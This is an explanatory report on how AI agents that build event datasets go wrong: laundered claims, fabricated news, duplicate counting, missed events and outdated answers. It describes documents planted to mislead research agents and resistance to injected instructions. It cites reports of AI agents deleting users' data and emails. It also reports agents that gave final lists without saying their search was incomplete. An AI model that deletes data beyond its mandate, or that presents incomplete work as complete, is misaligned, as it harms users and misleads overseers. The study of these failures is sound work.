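*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested both problems with invented facts about invented places, people and things, so no model could already know the answers. In each of 100 scenarios, the model received five pages that agreed on a claim, such as the year a town was founded. All five led back to one weak origin, such as a guess on a forum, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire, and the pages showed which of them cited which. In 96 matched controls, at least two independent primary records supported the claim. The model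 had to answer a question about the claim and state how well established the answer was. Another model judged whether the answer presented the claim as established fact. The laundering rate is the share of weak-origin scenarios in which it did.

The rate was 96% for GPT-4o-mini, 72% for GPT-4o and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 5% for o3, 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last five models still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims, so they weren't rejecting claims indiscriminately.

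Some of the low rates depended on the origin sounding unreliable. In another test by Jiao and colleagues, every page had the same neutral style and only the citations differed. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims that rested on one origin and 93 of 100 that rested on two. Haiku accepted 68 and 75, so it hardly used the citations. Haiku would probably accept a rumour written in the style of an official notice.

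The hand-off test most closely resembles how an agent team fills a table. Four models each read the pages and wrote a short summary, then answered from the summary without seeing the pages again. In some runs, the summary came with a label for the kind of source behind the claim.

| Model | Recognised the weak origin when asked | Stated the claim as fact, from its own summary | With its own label added | With a label from Claude Opus |
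|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised when a claim had a weak origin, but its summaries usually left that judgement out. Putting a label in a separate field preserved it. However, the models followed the label even when it was wrong. When a weaker model labelled 41 of the claims with weak origins as independently sourced, they presented those claims as fact in 159 of 164 answers. Adding a column for the kind of source therefore helps only if the model that fills it in labels sources accurately.

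The four models in the hand-off test are old, and each hand-off carried a single claim. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, including the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Working from pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established, and Opus presented one. The study didn't include forecasts, but they can lose their "might" or "plans to" in the same way. GDELT's records of protests that people had only planned are an earlier example of this error.

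### Finding the step that went wrong

When a record turns out to be false, its owner will want to know which step produced it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find that step from the log of an agent's run. The study used 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, by seven agent systems on tasks with known answers. In 443 runs, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer, and human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right one.

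One classification divides agents' errors into five categories. Planning errors include starting from a false assumption. Retrieval errors include badly worded searches and summaries that misstate a page. Reasoning errors are wrong conclusions or calculations. Human-interaction errors come from incorrect information that the user supplied. Tool-use errors include giving a tool the wrong input or skipping a tool the task needed, such as the one that opens a page.

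The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five commercial models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors but only 11.6% on tool-use errors. For three models examined in detail, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 the log one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as much text.

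These figures understate what models can do on typical runs, because Liu and colleagues removed the runs on which four judging models fully agreed. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the faulty step only 77.9% of the time. The models date from 2025, and none of the tasks was to compile a dataset. Still, a project that stores the supporting passage for each value as it works won't need this kind of reconstruction.

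### Fabricated sources

An agent can copy a source accurately and still record a falsehood. BNN Breaking, a news site that used AI to write its articles, published a false story about the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 753*, MSN.com featured it with Fanning's photograph under the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". An agent compiling a list of prosecutions could have recorded Fanning's name, the charge and a link to a well-known portal. BNN has since gone dormant, but that doesn't remove any records others took from it.

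BNN was one of many machine-written sites. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 589* describes scores of them, based on a 2023 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard later found hundreds more. One was called CountyLocalNews.com, and an agent might trust a site with that name for a story about a sheriff's deputy.

The people running those sites mostly wanted clicks, but people can also plant text to mislead AI systems. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that supported false conclusions, varied their style and apparent authority, and tested Gemini Deep Research and two other research agents on them. When models checked the documents separately, they consistently classed them as misleading, but the agents sometimes endorsed the false conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research made this less common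 but didn't eliminate it. This controlled experiment is evidence that agents are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how much planted text is on the web.

A model that resists planted commands can still record false information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A model can learn to ignore a web page that tells it to change its task, but a false article about a police beating contains no such instruction and looks like what the user asked for.

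A website can also show an agent different text from what it shows people. As *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, a reader who can't open a cited page can't tell whether the agent made up the address, someone deleted the page, or the site showed the agent something else.

### What a quoted passage can catch

Berkane and colleagues' copied-passage check catches invented events, because there is no passage to copy. It catches invented values only if the project requires a passage for each value. Otherwise, an agent can copy a genuine sentence about a beating and still invent the number of people injured.

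Someone also has to check what the passage refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI agents, distinguishes numbers that nobody produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment. It notes that no earlier study had measured how common each is. In a misconduct dataset, the second kind of error would be a count of injuries taken from another incident in the same article. A program that only searches the page for the number will accept that count.

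Whether an agent records a rumour as fact depends on which page it reads. The union official's own words include "might", but a website repeating them may leave it out. In a small pilot by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini presented none of 30 weak claims as fact when every page kept the original caveat. When the search returned only confident repetitions, GPT-4o-mini presented 23 of the 30 as fact, and Claude Haiku presented 5.

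Comparing a record with its source page can't detect a fabricated article, because the record does match the page. Detecting the fabrication requires evidence that doesn't derive from the article, such as court records or the account of a reporter who was there. Finding the same story on a second website doesn't help verify it, and the appearance of BNN's article on MSN didn't either.

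## Why does one event get counted several times?

The false BNN story reached readers twice because MSN republished it. Outlets also republish accurate news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out the matching versions of many articles. Most of the copies were news-agency stories, licensed material, or articles shared among newspapers with the same owner.

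Reporters also cover the same event independently and follow it for days or months. Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,245 newspaper articles by hand for a dataset of violence in Colombia (*Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*). Of these, 734 described just 189 events, and each of the other 1,511 described an event that no other article covered. The articles therefore covered 1,700 events, and a dataset with one record per article would have overstated the total by 32%.

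### How deduplication works

The first step is to choose which pairs of reports to compare. Ten thousand reports make about 50 million pairs, too many to send to a language model, and nearly all of them describe different events. A model that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a thousand would still make about 50,000 false matches. Projects therefore compare only reports that are close in time and have something else in common, such as a place. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept pairs of Chinese news reports dated within a month of each other if the events had similar descriptions and a participant in common. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses a four-day window. A short window reduces the number of comparisons but misses duplicates that appear later. With either window, the program in the invented misconduct project would not compare the January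 article about a beating with the lawsuit filed in July.

Next, a program scores how similar the two texts are. One method cuts each text into overlapping five-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences the texts share by the total number of distinct sequences across both. If two articles have 400 sequences each and share 320, the score is 320 ÷ 480, or 0.67. Metales and colleagues counted any score of 0.6 or higher as a copy. Their detector caught 92% of reprints that they had edited as a local paper might, by cutting the agency credit and the last paragraphs. But when they had three language models reword 200 articles each, it caught none. Machine-written news sites can therefore produce duplicates that this method misses.

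Another common score, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so a shared village name counts for more than the word "police". An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so two articles can score as similar even if they share few words. Metales and colleagues found that independent reports of one event had embeddings nearly as similar as those of rewrites of one report. That suits a project that counts events, because it needs to merge both kinds of report. But reports of two beatings at the same jail a week apart may also have very similar embeddings.

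A language model can then decide whether the remaining pairs match, but its answer depends on the rules in the prompt. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of how markets react to what US administrations say about the central bank, used a prompt that told the model to compare who acted, what they did, when and where. The prompt also told it to treat commentary on an event as a separate event. That rule makes sense in a study of public statements, but in a misconduct dataset it would count every editorial about a beating as another incident.

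Finally, the program has to turn matched pairs into groups. The simplest rule, chaining, treats A, B and C as one event if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C have little in common. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used this rule on posts on X about AI systems acting against their users' wishes. The program could join groups of posts that named the same product and the same action, had some wording in common and fell within 60 days. It wrongly chained together six posts about Claude deleting data, which described six separate events spread over 67 days, including the loss of an app's files in December and of a Downloads folder in March.

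The researchers found this error by using Claude Opus 4.6 to review every group of three or more posts. The review itself wrongly split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although two of the posts described the same deleted database and another two the same wiped codebase. Overall, deduplication reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts and would have made up an eighth of the dataset without deduplication.

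Anderson and colleagues avoided chaining unrelated events together by requiring every article in a group to match every other article in it. This rule can also split a real event in two, because an early report and a late one may each match the articles in between but not each other.

A merged record should list the reports behind it and mark which ones are copies, so that a model checking it later doesn't count repetition as confirmation. When Metales and colleagues showed the small model phi4 false claims about invented people, it accepted 21% after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names.

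### Strict and loose thresholds

A similarity score needs a threshold above which two texts count as duplicates. A strict threshold leaves duplicates in the dataset, while a loose one merges things that are distinct. *The New York Times* measured both effects on about 2.7 million pages of documents about Jeffrey Epstein that the US Department of Justice released in January 2026. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe a search agent that flagged duplicate pages so that reporters could concentrate on new material. One person labelled 400 pairs of pages, and the results, weighted to represent the whole release, were:

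| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Flagged pairs that were real duplicates | Real duplicates that the tool flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92 (used by the newspaper) | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

The newspaper chose 0.92 because its reporters wanted as few repeats as possible. At that setting, 72% of the flagged pairs weren't duplicates, so a project counting distinct pages would wrongly merge many of them. At 0.97, it would miss three-quarters of the real duplicates. The same trade-off applies to news about events, but the percentages don't, because they come from scanned pages, many of them standard forms.

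Two methods can also give very different totals from the same reports. In *Mastering the Media Hype*, Zavarella, Piskorski and colleagues (2021) tested a rule-based program from the European Commission on the 2011 war in Libya. The program recorded 802 events, compared with 466 in ACLED. Linking related news stories before extracting events cut the total to 342, while merging similar records after extraction instead cut it to 527. Neither method made the program's counts track ACLED's more closely across places and weeks. The researchers suspect that the program located events too coarsely, so merging combined separate events in the same region.

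The results for Mali show why the total is a poor way to judge duplication. The program recorded 496 events there and ACLED 525, so the raw total looked about right. Removing duplicates lowered it to 455. The duplicates had probably offset some of the events the program missed.

Anderson and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled articles to identify pairs that reported the same event, using text similarity, the places mentioned and the number of days between reports. In a test with equal numbers of matching and distinct pairs, it caught 95% of the matches but also matched 28% of the distinct pairs. For the full collection, they therefore accepted only pairs scored at 0.95 or higher, partly because this threshold removed about the same share of articles as their hand labelling had. This makes the final total of 78,685 events plausible, but it doesn't show that the right articles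 were merged.

### Why famous events gain the most

Suppose a program merges 95% of extra reports correctly, and each report it fails to merge becomes a record of its own. The average number of records for one event is then:

records = 1 + 0.05 × (reports − 1)

If each report after the first has a 5% chance of being mistaken for a new event, an event with 3 reports yields 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 1.1 records on average. An event with 40 reports yields 1 + 0.05 × 39, or 2.95. The more widely reported event is counted more often even though the error rate per report is the same.

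Counting events more than once changes the make-up of a dataset as well as its size. If 90 of 100 real events have 3 reports each and the other 10 have 40 each, the dataset will contain about 99 records of the lesser-known events and 29.5 of the famous ones. The famous events are then 10% of the real events but 23% of the records. If reporters pay more attention to deaths than to injuries, the share of deaths in the dataset will be too high.

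Counting events more than once can also create a false trend. Suppose a state has 100 incidents of police misconduct in each of two years. In the first year, each incident gets 3 reports, and the dataset contains 110 records. In the second, a scandal makes editors more interested, so each incident gets 12 reports, and the dataset contains 155 records. A campaign group could announce a 41% rise in misconduct when only press coverage had risen.

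Real errors are less regular than this. Unmerged reports may match each other and form one extra record instead of several, for example when every article about a lawsuit gives the same wrong date. With chaining, each new report of a famous event also has more chances to find a match, but this raises the risk of drawing in other events. The general pattern still appears in practice. Zavarella and colleagues found that their program recorded too many events at peaks of news coverage and often missed small ones. GDELT and ICEWS also recorded some protests repeatedly, and GDELT writes a separate row for each pair of participants or type of action, as *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* points out.

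### The Global Terrorism Database test

The most complete test of deduplication with a language model used the methods of the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff at the University of Maryland code attacks by hand. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the database's experts 500 documents from February 2022. The experts sorted them into 371 event sets, each containing all the documents about one attack. Several automatic methods then sorted the same documents.

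Precision and recall here apply to the documents in each event set, not to the records in a dataset.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Sets identical to the experts' (of 371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, from the database's existing system | 0.19 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Embeddings with a similarity threshold | 0.89 | 0.51 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini comparing whole documents | 0.36 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini after splitting documents by event | 0.65 | 0.66 | 203 |
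| Summary-based grouping, OpenAI embeddings | 0.36 | 0.45 | 85 |
| Summary-based grouping, Gemini embeddings | 0.32 | 0.36 | 60 |
| Summary-based grouping, ModernBERT | 0.20 | 0.20 | 15 |
| Summary-based grouping, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.10 | 7 |

The best method reproduced 203 of the 371 sets (55%). The documents that embeddings grouped usually belonged together, but embeddings left out about half of the documents that should have been included, as a strict threshold would.

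Splitting the documents helped so much because many covered several events, such as a weekly round-up of attacks in a region. An event had 2.95 documents on average, and the average document covered about two events. A round-up of five attacks matches a report on any one of them, so comparing whole documents can merge all five into one event. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini cut each document into sections about single events before comparing them. Anderson and colleagues had instead dropped 59,380 articles that covered several events, on the assumption that other articles would report those events separately. Dropping them makes merging easier but loses any attack that appeared only in a round-up.

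Summary-based grouping has the model write a summary of each group and then reassigns each document to the group with the closest summary. It cost less than a third as much as comparing whole documents in pairs. But the published cost calculation assumes 371 groups, the number the experts had found. People running a real project wouldn't know that number in advance.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could help experts fill in the records. The experts coded nine fields, such as the target and the number killed, for 212 event sets, and the model's suggestions cut their time by 25%. They used its suggestion 92% of the time for the country, but only 40% of the time for the exact location. Experts who saw the suggestions also agreed with each other more often. The suggestions may have helped them find the right answer, or several experts may have accepted the same wrong one.

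The suggestions were least reliable when the documents didn't contain the answer. The experts had marked a value as unavailable in 726 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied one anyway in 533 of them (73%). Gu and colleagues told eight other models to reply "NA" if the information wasn't present, but even the best of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied a value in 442 cases (61%), and the worst, Mixtral 8x7B, did so in 702 (97%). Some of these answers may have been reasonable inferences, since the models didn't have the database's full codebook. An invented casualty figure also makes deduplication harder, because two records of one attack may no longer look alike.

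GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and it was asked only whether two articles "describe the same incident", with no definition of an incident. Newer models do much better on single pairs. In the test by Wen and colleagues, models judged whether events in two Chinese news reports were the same. GPT-5.2-Pro was right 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 93% and Gemini 3 Pro 91%, but the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 74% of the time. The test favoured pairs that models such as GPT-4o had initially got wrong, so these are strong results. A current model would therefore probably reproduce more than 203 of the 371 sets. We can't estimate how many more from this test, because a set is correct only if every decision about its documents is correct, and the test didn't include grouping.

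### When one report gives a day and another a month

A program that merges records only when their fields match exactly will miss duplicates, because reports of one event rarely give the same details. One document in the terrorism test described an attack on a vehicle in Barangay Palampas, in the Philippines, "on Sunday". Another gave the same village but dated the attack February 20. That day was a Sunday in 2022, but a program can connect the two reports only if it has the first article's publication date.

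A date with no day is harder to match. A program that compares text treats "June 2011" and "20 June 2011" as different dates, so it keeps two records. If it compares only the month and year, the two records match, but so do any two bombings in the same town that June. A better approach is to store the earliest and latest possible day for each event, treat overlapping ranges as a possible match, and use other details to confirm it. Donnay, Dunford and colleagues (2019) automated this kind of comparison for conflict datasets, using location, time and event type together.

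Anderson and colleagues had to match their Colombian records, which gave only the month, against an official list that gave the day. They accepted a match if the events fell in the same or neighbouring months, involved the same type of violence and had participants in common. When they required every participant to match and the places to be within 20 kilometres of each other, 5.9% of their events matched the list. Loosening the rules to require only one shared participant and a distance of up to 40 kilometres raised the figure to 10.2%, with no change to the records.

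Some projects leave out records they can't compare. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, combined eight organisations' lists of people killed in Syria for the United Nations. According to *Tallying Syria's War Dead* (De Silva, 2025), the group excluded anyone whose full name, date of death or province was missing, because it couldn't tell whether that person was already on another list. This produces a minimum count, though some duplicates can remain, as Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) warned about the group's figure of 191,369 identified killings between March 2011 and April 2014.

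## Which events do agents miss?

Duplicates raise a total and missing events lower it, so the total can look plausible even when a dataset has both errors, as happened for Mali. Missing events are harder to detect because, unlike duplicates, they leave no row for someone to inspect.

### Six filters between an event and a record

An event has to pass six filters before it becomes a record. The table shows how an incident of police misconduct could fail at each one.

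| Filter | How an incident could fail | Where the loss arises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | A deputy hits a man in a cell with no camera | Sources |
| Someone reports it | The county's only newspaper has closed | Sources |
| The report is online and readable | The article is behind a paywall, or the court filing is a poor scan | Sources and agent |
| The search engine returns it | The article is in Spanish and the query is in English | Agent |
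| The agent opens it | It is the twelfth result and the agent stops at ten | Agent |
| The codebook admits it | The rules require an upheld complaint and the case is still open | Codebook |

Recall for the whole chain is the product of the six filters' pass rates, where each rate is the share of events reaching a filter that pass it. If the pass rate at every filter is 95% for incidents in a large city, about 74% of them become records (0.95⁶). If it is 80% for incidents in a rural county, only 26% do (0.8⁶). With equal numbers of real incidents, the city would appear to have nearly three times as many as the county. A better agent can narrow this gap only at the filters it controls, because it cannot find incidents that nobody reported.

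A dataset can also include an event but leave out its deaths, depending on its coding rules. UCDP sometimes puts uncertain deaths only in its high estimate and enters zero as its best estimate. It does this, for example, when the only reasonable claim comes from a biased source, or when a person may have been injured or captured rather than killed. According to figures in *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), these rules apply to 30,745 events, or 10.5% of the total. The rules guard against inflated claims, but anyone who adds up only the best estimates counts no deaths for these events.

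### What the sources leave out

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* measured how unevenly the English-language press covers conflict in 22 countries. For each country, it computed:

attention ratio = average monthly number of articles in GDELT ÷ average monthly number of events in ACLED

The averages cover the 74 months from January 2020 to February 2026. The study counted distinct web addresses of articles about protest, coercion or violence, because GDELT may create several rows for one article. Myanmar had the lowest ratio, with 0.29 articles per event, and Israel had the highest, with 63.9. The study reports that Israel's ratio was 224 times Myanmar's, slightly more than the rounded figures give. Ukraine had about 1.1 million articles but 266,664 events, so its ratio was only 4.21.

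A ratio of 0.29 means 29 articles for every 100 events. If each article described only one event, at least 71 events would have no English-language article in GDELT. The true number could be lower if some articles cover several events, or higher if several articles cover the same one. A high ratio doesn't guarantee full coverage, since most of the articles may be about a few famous attacks, and some may not be about local violence at all. Poland's ratio, for example, was high because of reporting on refugees from Ukraine.

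The ratio therefore measures press attention, not recall. According to the study, the real gap is probably larger, because ACLED itself misses more events in countries where the press has little access. Since GDELT leans towards English, an agent that searches in languages such as Burmese and Hausa could recover some of the missing events. News-based databases of AI incidents have a similar bias towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

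A model's background knowledge can't make up for thin coverage. The study gave two models only a country's name and a period, and asked whether deaths would rise sharply. Llama 3.3 predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no rises in 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, and so missed all five that occurred. An agent that relied on such predictions to decide whether a month was actually quiet or its search had missed events would often be wrong.

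### How the language of a question changes the answer

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, took airstrikes from UCDP's data and repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people each one had killed. They asked about Israeli strikes on Gaza in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish and Kurdish. The death tolls were 34% lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language (Hebrew or Turkish) than in Arabic or Kurdish.

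When prompted in the attacker's language, GPT-3.5 was also more likely to produce answers that denied a strike had happened or described an attack by the other side. A project that used such answers to confirm possible events would leave out real ones.

Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute part of the difference to media coverage, since more reports about the dead exist in the language of the people attacked. The model also made errors. In both languages, it gave higher death tolls than Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, probably because it used figures from deadlier, better-known attacks or running totals for the conflict. The higher of two answers is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

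The study covered only two conflicts, both with a sharp language divide, and GPT-3.5 answered from memory. A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same trends. An agent that reads web pages is less likely to mix up two strikes, but the language of its query still affects which pages it finds. It may also misread those pages. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* points out that a model can't reliably extract facts from a page in a language it was poorly trained in. A project on a war between two language groups should search in both languages and store the query language with each record, so someone can check whether the two searches found different events.

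### How complete are agents' lists?

Testing completeness requires questions with a known full answer. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One asked for the date, tour, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the full answer has 533 rows. The best system, a team of agents using o3, got 5.1% of tables completely right. People working alone, with any tools they liked, got 20%. The later conference version gives 7% for the best system.

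Recall was lower than precision in every part of the test, so the agents missed more items than they wrongly included. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to break a broad request into enough separate searches. When a search returned nothing useful, many gave up instead of trying other search terms.

Scores were much higher by 2026. In OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), which tested search set-ups on the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.0% on individual items and completed 21 of 100 tables. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna completed 22, the most of any model. These models read only the excerpts that search engines returned, so agents that open full pages should do better.

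Letting GPT-5.6 Sol search for up to 25 turns instead of one raised its item score from 79.8% to 84.0% and its share of complete tables from 13% to 21%. With the same 25-turn limit, it scored 84.0% using the Perplexity search engine but 77.4% using Exa. But among the twenty systems in the Korean test, Jeong found that neither more searches nor more spending closed the gap between finding the right rows and filling them in correctly.

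Stopping a search early can create selection bias, as one of OpenRouter's examples shows. A model was asked to list abortion clinics within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California. With a single search turn, it found three of the six clinics, all in Fresno, and missed those in Madera, Merced and Tulare. A map based on that list would show no clinics in the surrounding towns.

Agents do better when the lists are shorter. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 questions, many requiring a complete list, such as all countries that met three conditions on population and health. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, answered 66.1% of the questions fully correctly. LLM Stats (2026) lists a score of 0.931 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate comparison of search set-ups, OpenRouter (2026) reports a best accuracy of 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5.

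Gupta and colleagues attribute many incomplete answers to when agents decide to stop searching. An agent has to distinguish items it hasn't found yet from items that don't exist, and nothing on the web shows when a search is complete. Obscure items were missing most often. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold the answer, couldn't open it and stopped. Gemini Deep Research reached the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer.

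### Why whole tables fail so often

A table is complete only if every row is present, every cell is right and nothing is extra. Suppose an agent gets each cell right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get a row of five cells right 86% of the time (0.97⁵) and a table of 50 such rows right 0.05% of the time (0.97²⁵⁰), or about once in 2,000 attempts. To complete half of such tables, it would need to get 99.7% of cells right.

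Agents' errors are not independent. If they were, an agent scoring 84% per item would almost never complete a table of even 100 cells, yet GPT-5.6 Sol completed a fifth of its tables. Its errors must have been concentrated in some tables while others were nearly perfect. An average score is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the particular table a campaign group is using.

A table with some missing rows can still be used to estimate roughly how many incidents occurred, but not to claim that a county had none, because a single missing row could make that claim false.

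### Missing what is already in the folder

When an agent misses a page on the open web, it is hard to tell whether the search engine failed to return it or the agent failed to look for it. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) removed the first possibility by giving agents closed collections of documents stored on a computer. The ten full collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, roughly 4% to 8% of them relevant. In one task, agents had to find every medical paper that reported a particular drug reaction. The results below come from random halves of each collection.

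| System | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, made to read every document | 80.8% | 43.5% | $29 |

The three agents could recognise relevant documents. Given samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, they averaged F1 scores of 93% to 94%. The high share of relevant documents made good precision easier, but it can't explain the fall in recall.

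The two GPT agents lost recall mainly because they left most documents unread. They read a small sample, wrote rules based on words and patterns, and applied them to the rest. In a search for statements that contradicted the passage beside them, GPT-6.1-Sol never read 98.9% of the 290,956 documents. Its average recall fell from 80.0% on a tenth of each collection to 48.4% on the whole collection, and GPT-6-Astra's fell from 84.3% to 53.1%. Opus usually divided the documents among helper models, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

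In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' final message didn't acknowledge that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus warned that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned some limitation. Users therefore can't assume that a list is complete just because the agent gave no warning.

For a fixed set of documents, such as every press release from one police department, a cheap model can read every document and a stronger one can recheck those it accepts. Based on the bottom row of the table, this may be a better method. Zhang and colleagues suggest it but didn't test it.

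### Estimating what is missing from two lists

A second list can show how much an agent has missed, even when nobody knows the true total. Suppose the agent finds 120 incidents in the invented state, and a legal aid group has its own list of 80. After matching, 48 incidents are on both lists.

| | On the group's list | Not on the group's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the agent | 48 | 72 | 120 |
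| Missed by the agent | 32 | 48 (estimated) | 80 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |

The agent found 48 of the group's 80 incidents, or 60%. If those incidents were neither easier nor harder to find than the rest, the agent also found about 60% of all incidents. Its 120 incidents are then 60% of the total:

estimated total = agent's list × second list ÷ incidents on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200

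Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. Allowing for chance alone, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 172 to 226.

Errors in the records or in matching them also distort the estimate. If the matching program fails to recognise 8 of the 48 shared incidents, the estimated total rises from 200 to 120 × 80 ÷ 40, or 240. If 12 of the agent's 120 records are fabricated, the correct calculation is 108 × 80 ÷ 48, or 180. Both lists must also cover the same place and period and use the same definition of an incident. Recent months need particular care because reporting delays may keep an incident off both lists.

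The most serious problem is that the lists may not be independent. Suppose the state had 200 incidents, but newspapers covered only 100. The agent finds 80 of those, and a volunteer who reads the same newspapers finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 80 × 60 ÷ 48, or 100 incidents. The agent's recall appears to be 80% when it is really 40%, because neither list could include the 100 incidents that no newspaper covered. Running the same agent twice has the same flaw. A second list is more useful if it comes from a different kind of source, such as hospital records or complaints to a legal aid group.

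Lists can also overlap too little. If one group interviews people in the north of a country and another in the south, few names will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

Investigators have used the method for killings at Srebrenica, in Timor-Leste and in Colombia, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019). *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) reprints data on 4,400 recorded civilian deaths in Kosovo between March and June 1999. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), the American Bar Association (ABA) and Human Rights Watch (HRW) each compiled one list from interviews with refugees. A fourth list came from exhumation reports. Applying the two-list formula to each pair gives very different totals:

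| Pair of lists | Deaths on each list | Deaths on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRW and OSCE | 685 and 1,786 | 224 | 5,462 |
| ABA and OSCE | 1,528 and 1,786 | 457 | 5,972 |
| HRW and exhumations | 685 and 1,910 | 193 | 6,779 |
| OSCE and exhumations | 1,786 and 1,910 | 478 | 7,137 |
| ABA and exhumations | 1,528 and 1,910 | 403 | 7,242 |
| ABA and HRW | 1,528 and 685 | 108 | 9,691 |

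The lowest and highest estimates both come from pairs of interview lists, so knowing how a list was made isn't enough to predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low. Statisticians need at least three lists to model even some of the links between them. Even then, they have to assume something about the deaths that appear on no list, and they can't test that assumption with the data. When a project has only two lists and both rely heavily on the same newspapers, its estimate is best treated as a minimum.

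## What goes wrong when sources are old, corrected or gone?

An agent can find an event, read a genuine article about it and still record something out of date. It may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the page, or the source may correct its report after the agent has copied it. A website may also republish an old article under a new date. Very recent events may not have reached the database yet, and if a page disappears, nobody can check the record against it.

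### Answers from memory

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model has no information about later changes unless it looks them up. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight models with web search would detect such changes, using deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some questions were direct, such as whether Anne Hidalgo was still mayor of Paris. Others were indirect, such as which leaders of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. A model failed an indirect question if it recommended the person who had died or left office.

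When asked directly and set to reason at length, the models nearly always found the change. When they answered indirect questions using their own company's search tool, the median drop in accuracy was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. In a second set-up, where every model had the same search tool, most failures on deaths occurred because the model never looked for the fact. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 23% of the questions about deaths.

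These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Phukan and colleagues kept only questions for which the model, without search, had named the outdated person all three times it was asked. But the same problem can arise when an agent compiles a dataset. If the invented misconduct project has a column for the current sheriff, nothing in the request suggests that the sheriff has changed, and the agent may fill in the name from memory. Requiring the agent to cite a page and a date for that column makes it look up the name.

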